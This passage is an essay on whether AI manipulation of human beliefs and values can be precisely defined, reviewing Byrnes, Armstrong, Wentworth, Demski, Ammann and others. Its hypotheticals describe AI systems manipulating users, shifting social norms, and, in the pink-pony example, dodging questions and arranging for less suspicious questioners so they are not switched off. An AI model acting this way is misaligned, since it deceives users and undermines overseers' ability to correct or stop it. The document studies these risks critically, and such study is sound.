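Steven Byrnes makes this objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He grants that indifference fits people's intuitions about manipulation quite well. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover difficult truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. For that he wants something like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where listeners are confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. Such an AI would be trying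 to influence what people end up believing, and Byrnes adds that beliefs and desires are entangled. His claim is about AI with motivations modeled on the human brain's, not about language models.

One commenter replies that the AI could aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, without aiming for a particular verdict. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to work around the prejudice. That could be harmful if the argument were a sound warning about a dangerous system. The risk seems worth accepting, though, because an AI permitted to overcome people's resistance could also do so when it was wrong.

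The reply handles entanglement better than one might expect. Suppose an AI explains how farmers keep pigs and is scored on how well listeners can answer factual questions afterward. Listeners can get full marks whether they give up bacon or keep eating it. The lesson may change what people value, but the AI isn't rewarded for that change.

Whether the AI stays indifferent depends on how its listeners' understanding is tested. Questions about the size of an animal's pen don't depend on the listener's values. But people often say that someone who can recite such facts and feels nothing hasn't really understood them. If the examiner agrees, the AI scores higher when its listeners care more, so it is no longer indifferent to their values. Sobel's fully informed adviser, who had to live each life to understand it, faced a similar difficulty. A designer who keeps to factual questions avoids this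 problem, but gives up some of the understanding people hope to gain from reflection.

Even a purely factual test can favor lessons that change people's values. If listeners remember harrowing stories best, an AI whose goal is for them to remember the facts will tell harrowing stories. Its listeners will then tend to leave with the same new opinion about bacon, even though the AI is not aiming for any particular opinion. Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition therefore matters as much for a teacher as for a recommender.

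Another commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants people to understand, and may not be able to tell that the theory is false. An AI in that position would treat disagreement as confusion and keep explaining. A better test would require listeners to state both the argument and the best objection to it, so that the AI gained nothing from agreement. This would work well for a disputed proof, but someone would still have to decide which objections a listener has to know on a question like whether a pig's pain matters as much as a person's.

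A third commenter would forbid AI systems from trying to shape people's beliefs except in ways that people have specifically permitted. An AI helping a company write rules for its models could explain the relevant considerations, but without trying to bring about particular rules. If it thought a proposed rule was a mistake, it could leave a note with its reasons, but it could not frame the whole discussion to lead people to a different rule. This restriction would rule out some useful persuasion, but people could see and respond to the influence that remained.

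### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed building indifference into an AI's training. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback does the opposite, because it rewards answers for their effects on the people who judge them. They propose instead an AI that only estimates the probability that statements are true. Its training aims to remove inconsistencies from those estimates, and does not draw on the answers the AI gives in use or on their consequences. They hope that an AI trained this way never develops preferences about the effects of its answers. It could still predict how people would respond to an answer, as the weather forecaster can.

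An AI like this can still influence the outcomes it predicts. A forecast that a bank will probably fail may start the run that ruins it, and a reassuring forecast may prevent one, so either could prove accurate. The AI has no reason to prefer either forecast, but the one it gives still decides what happens. Someone who asks whether they will regret not having children could be in a similar position, if a confident answer either way would shape how they came to feel.

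Teaching also requires turning the predictor's probabilities into a lesson. Bengio and colleagues put any goal-directed work into separate program code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a check on it. To teach, that code could draft a hundred explanations, use the predictor to estimate how likely the pupil is to understand each one, and choose the best. The combined system would then choose its words for their effect on the pupil's mind, as Byrnes says a teacher must. The advantage over an ordinary chatbot is that an inspector could read the code and confirm that it ranks explanations by whether the pupil will understand them and never by how the pupil will vote. But the inspector could not tell from the code whether the explanations that teach best also tend to move votes in one direction.

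## Whether a precise definition of manipulation can exist: Armstrong, Byrnes and their critics

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that explaining and manipulating use the same methods, so a useful definition of manipulation may be unable to separate them. When the lessons that teach best also change votes, that may not be a coincidence. Another researcher had asked whether one could at least assume that some tolerable definition exists in principle. Armstrong had once thought so, but now doubted it.

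His argument begins with an AI's motive to influence people. An AI that needs people to do something can gain by influencing what they do. Even a friendly AI has a motive, because it would want people to be happy, and that is a goal about their states of mind. Only an AI that is indifferent to what people do and feel has no reason to influence them.

Suppose a well-meaning doctor explains a heart condition by leaving out most of the biochemistry, stressing the blocked artery and passing quickly over exceptions that would only confuse the patient. A doctor who wanted to sell an unnecessary operation would do the same. Requiring both doctors to tell the truth wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would requiring the whole truth, since either could still choose the order of the facts, as the flat-hunting AI did with its eight.

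Armstrong concludes that the only remaining difference is whether the patient ends up understanding the situation better. That is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for it would be aiming to produce a particular state of mind in the patient. The test also depends on the result, whereas people usually think manipulation depends on the means used.

A reader objected that this would make every teacher a manipulator, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do see secular schooling as indoctrination. Education tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He welcomes those changes, but thinks nobody can tell education from indoctrination without relying on some of their own values.

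The reply is more convincing for teaching history than for teaching long division. An arithmetic teacher also aims at a state of mind, and people accept this because hardly anyone objects to children being able to divide. So aiming at a state of mind cannot be wrong in itself. Armstrong's argument still shows that someone has to decide which aims are acceptable.

The same reader suggested borrowing from computer security, where allowing only approved programs is safer than blocking known threats. Developers would define explanation and permit nothing else. Armstrong thinks explanation can be defined, but isn't confident that anyone can define it in a way that excludes manipulation. The flat-hunting AI illustrates the difficulty, since any approved list would include all eight of its facts.

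Armstrong still sees some hope. Extreme manipulation differs from explanation, and developers can ban particular practices, which should help most while an AI's abilities are limited. They can also give the AI values close to people's own, so it has less to gain by manipulating them. He thinks these measures, perhaps with physical restrictions on the AI, might make serious manipulation very unlikely. But the bans will help only if the permitted methods are weaker than the forbidden ones, and DeepMind's experiment found no such difference for views on public policy.

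### Byrnes on free will

On May 11, 2026, Byrnes published *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, in which he tries to explain why definitions of manipulation keep failing. He studies how to build AI with motives like those of the human brain. Such an AI might want both to give people as much pleasure as possible and to respect social norms. Byrnes worries that it would gradually shift the norms until they allowed it to put everyone on heroin, or something like it. He therefore wants what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition exact enough to keep its meaning when an AI optimizes against it.

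His argument has three steps, beginning with how people ordinarily think about choice. Someone watching a friend reach for a cup of coffee can't predict each movement, but can predict that the friend will drink it. According to Byrnes, people explain this by imagining a self inside the friend that acts freely and wants the coffee without anything causing it to. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the act to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's, and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't.

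The second step is that no uncaused self exists. People's deepest wants have causes in their biology and circumstances, and the better an AI understood those causes, the less it would need the idea of a free inner self. It would see a person somewhat as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, which has no will of its own to respect.

In the third step, Byrnes argues that a rule against manipulation might not bind such an AI. He compares the notion of manipulation to the impression that the moon follows you as you walk home. A NASA engineer can have this impression every night and still plot good lunar trajectories by using a different model of the moon at work. Likewise, an AI might keep its notion of manipulation but plan its conversations with a far better model of people that doesn't include that notion. Byrnes adds that people who are good at influencing others rarely feel bound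 by the notion either, since they call what they do inspiration or leadership.

The first step is the weakest. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will, as A telling H something false while predicting that H will then act in a way that suits A. Byrnes replied that particular cases may not need free will, but that people's whole way of thinking about manipulation developed around it. That may be true, but people don't seem to treat every prediction as a threat to freedom. If you are certain that an honest friend will return a lost wallet, you don't think the friend is any less free. An explanation seems to threaten freedom when it leaves out the person's reasons, as in Byrnes's example of a hormone that makes people hungry. The ordinary concept of freedom may therefore require choices to have the right kind of cause, rather than no cause.

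The second step is partly right. Better prediction does make it harder to avoid steering people, as it did for Carolyn in her cafeteria, though that difficulty has nothing to do with free will. But better prediction does not make the concept of manipulation meaningless. An AI that could predict Ahmed perfectly could also work out, more exactly than we could, whether he would have pressed the button had he known what it did.

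Argument alone can't settle the third step, because it depends on how an AI's goals become attached to its concepts during training. Byrnes concedes that an early AI might share our intuitions about free will and achieve a great deal before those intuitions stopped guiding it.

Byrnes argues that manipulation has no useful True Name, partly on the evidence of several failed definitions. For example, the researcher Abram Demski had suggested recognizing an agent by whether we can predict its results better than its methods, as when we know a chess grandmaster will beat us but can't foresee the moves. Byrnes points out that someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, who then devised brilliant plans to make them, would still count as an agent by this test. Such failures show that the problem is hard, but they are weaker evidence that it has no solution.

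### Rebuilding the concept without uncaused will

Byrnes had criticized Max Harms's penalty on changing people's values. Harms replied in a comment on the essay that Byrnes was discarding too much. In control theory, the mathematics of self-correcting systems, a system controls for something if it acts to shrink the gap between that thing and a target. A thermostat controls for 20 degrees, though nobody thinks it has an uncaused will. Harms believes that corrigibility and related concepts can be rebuilt from these ideas with a little work.

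Byrnes accepts that a muddled everyday concept can have a precise counterpart that captures much of it. The definition identifies what a system is aiming at now, but it doesn't distinguish a good reason for changing that aim from a bad one. If someone turns the thermostat's dial from 20 to 25, the thermostat controls for 25 just as well as it did for 20.

Wentworth argues indirectly that a precise concept of manipulation must exist. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. Suppose one part has to dry a sweater before a party, while another has to make sure the sweater's owner looks nice. The first could do its job better by taking over the second and making it work on the sweater too. If parts did this constantly, the whole system could never complete a complicated plan. Since powerful general intelligence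 seems possible, Wentworth infers that there must be some way to keep parts from manipulating one another. He guesses that different intelligent systems would arrive at much the same one.

Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks that a person drying a sweater keeps the party in the back of their mind, and that this larger goal takes priority in any conflict. Wentworth answered that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Another commenter gave a better example of what needs explaining. A person who has to buy food will happily set a reminder, but won't consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier at the shop. Even if the mind has no separate parts, something makes the first way of managing your future self acceptable and the second unthinkable.

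Wentworth's argument gives good reason to expect that some rule of this kind exists, but that rule may be the wrong one for people. The parts of a mind serve a goal that is already settled, so they need only avoid overwriting one another's tasks, but a person talking to an AI is often still working out what to want. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that only wants paperclips would resist any change to its goal, so it would never have to tell a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

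Demski's reply deals directly with people who change their minds. It uses the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for how people should regard their own future opinions:

P(X, now | P(X, later) = q) = q.

If you learn that you will later be 80% confident of something, you should be 80% confident of it now. This principle has exceptions, such as opinions you will hold when drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person can defer to the later view in this way, and illegitimate otherwise. For example, people who expect heroin to make them want more of it don't treat that future craving as evidence that heroin is good for them.

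This seems to be the most promising of the replies, because it lets people's values change and doesn't require their choices to be unpredictable. But Demski doesn't offer it as a full definition, and he expects that what makes a change legitimate is as complicated as human values. The principle also allows steering. The judge's 50% confidence that a flagged defendant is guilty deserves the trust that the principle requires, even though the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce that confidence.

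### The person's own standards and the pink ponies

Several of Byrnes's readers think a precise definition is unnecessary. One agrees that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, but proposes letting the people concerned decide what counts as manipulation. The user would tell the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. In this reader's view, the outcome might not be the one people would want most, but they would like it a great deal.

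Another reader objected with an imaginary AI whose goal is a future full of pink ponies. It looks for the conversation that would produce the most ponies, excluding any that its user would call manipulative. Thinking about this beforehand, the user expects to be badly manipulated, but notices nothing wrong during the conversation.

The first reader wasn't troubled, arguing that if the AI never does anything you consider manipulative and you end up wanting ponies, perhaps you simply like ponies. An honest AI would also have to admit that it was fond of ponies and meant to keep describing pony-filled futures in flattering terms, and you could tell it to stop. The critic answered that anyone who heard this should switch the AI off, and the AI would know that. It could steer the conversation away from the question, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask it. It could even commit beforehand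 to a milder plan, so that its honest answer sounded harmless.

The proposal is ambiguous about when the user's standards apply. Let N(π) be the number of ponies that policy π produces, and let Mₜ(π) be 1 if the user at time t would call the policy manipulative and 0 if not. The AI then chooses π to

maximize N(π), subject to Mₜ(π) = 0.

If t is the end of the conversation, the AI can satisfy the condition by changing the user's standards, just as the flat-hunting AI could change the tenant's taste in flats. It can't do this if t is the beginning. But the user can't inspect every possible conversation in advance, so the AI has to predict the user's verdicts or summarize its plans. It can then look for plans that the user would approve from the summary but reject after seeing the details.

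The first reader's best answer was that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would not look for such plans. It would use all its intelligence to notice when it was about to manipulate someone, and it could hardly outwit itself. That seems right for an AI that puts the instruction above everything else. Such an AI could manage with a rough standard, as a conscientious human assistant does. But the critic expects that training will in practice leave AI systems with other strong aims, such as getting positive feedback. If an AI maximizes one of those aims and treats the user's standards only as a limit, the standards fail wherever the user's judgment has a gap.

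Byrnes also worries that everyone's standards could shift together. If AI systems learn what counts as manipulation from human judgment and culture, and also gradually change that culture, the standard they learn will change too. He isn't sure how serious this is, because an AI might notice the pattern and object to it.

Asking for consent in advance would help in some cases. One commenter notes that people agree to therapy and coaching, which are meant to change them. Another replies that some clients later feel their therapist manipulated them. They had signed up expecting therapy to do them good, but had not approved in advance of everything the therapist might do.

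Another commenter would check whether the outcome depends on who the user is, rather than rely on the user's verdict. Suppose the pony-loving AI talks to a hundred people, including some who hate horses, and all of them end up wanting ponies. We could have predicted that without knowing anything about them, which suggests manipulation. A good adviser's hundred clients would end up wanting different things. The test needs no theory of free will, and researchers could run it on real systems. But it would wrongly flag a true warning that a bridge has collapsed, because a hundred drivers who hear it will all turn around. The commenter also acknowledges that an AI could pass more easily by letting each person choose between pink ponies and magenta mermaids.

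### Judging a change of values by how it came about

Other researchers ask when a change in someone's values is legitimate, rather than what counts as manipulation. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, begins a series of essays by arguing that people's values really can change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* adds that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. It concludes that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, which would rule out an AI that froze everybody's values.

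Evidence that AI influences people's values has grown since then. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which talking to a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and the shift was still there 14 days later. The participants rated how immoral certain acts were, which is narrower than a person's values as a whole, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the problem as hypothetical.

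Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about, not by the values it produced, and gives three cases in which someone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something his friend hears in jazz, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system kept suggesting videos of it. Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

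Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back at any point. This seems a better guide than most definitions of manipulation, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much jazz is worth. One drawback, which Ammann accepts, is that it would rule out pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war.

Readers raised harder cases. An antidepressant can chemically change what a person wants, and few people would call that illegitimate if the patient chose to take it. People who join a new social group tend to absorb its values without deciding to. Ammann calls the account provisional and wants to test it against parenting and education, where the person who changes has little control.

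With AI, being able to stop doesn't much protect someone who no longer wants to. Finley could have closed the app at any time. An AI that made its lessons steadily more absorbing could leave users free to quit with little risk that any would.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, had to turn this kind of distinction into working criteria. It does not count a change as a distortion of someone's values if the person reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically theirs. Reviewers can apply this test to real conversations, and it does not treat learning something from an AI as distortion. But Nadia would also pass the test after reading the novel that turns people into egoists, because she would feel that she now saw things correctly.

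In a paper whose current version dates from July 2026, Kanwal and Tran turn the aims described earlier, such as coherent values and reflective endorsement, into five limits on how an AI may change a person.

Elsa's case is a good test of these limits if we imagine an AI in place of the cult. She endorses her love of jazz, her urges and values now agree perfectly, and she needn't believe anything false about jazz. Kanwal and Tran also want an AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want, but this AI might claim it was sure. The remaining limit is on how far and how fast a person's views may move from a chosen baseline. It would apply equally to an AI that had helped Daniel develop the same taste at his own request, because it measures the size of a change and Elsa's case differs from Daniel's in how the change happened.

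The formula for that limit also has some odd consequences. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

Suppose an AI tutor gives a pupil a lasting interest in mathematics, 2 points above the baseline on some scale, and the budget B is 100. If the gap is added up weekly, the total reaches 100 after 50 weeks, although the pupil's interest hasn't changed since the first week. A passing craze of 10 points that lasted five weeks would use only half the budget. The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so the AI could produce the largest permitted gap in a single week.

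Better formulas could fix these faults, but the choice of baseline is a more fundamental problem. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with all the numerical limits. They suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor rather than no tutor. They also concede that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone already heading toward addiction or violence. Their framework makes such choices explicit, so people can argue about them.

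If every definition depends on choices like these, people could make the choices openly for each kind of AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. The standard for a letting agency's assistant could require it to list the facts about every flat in the same order, and nobody would have to define manipulation first. Agreed rules seem more achievable than a True Name. They would still need revising as AI systems found new ways to influence people, and by then many of the people negotiating the revisions would have spent years taking advice from those systems.
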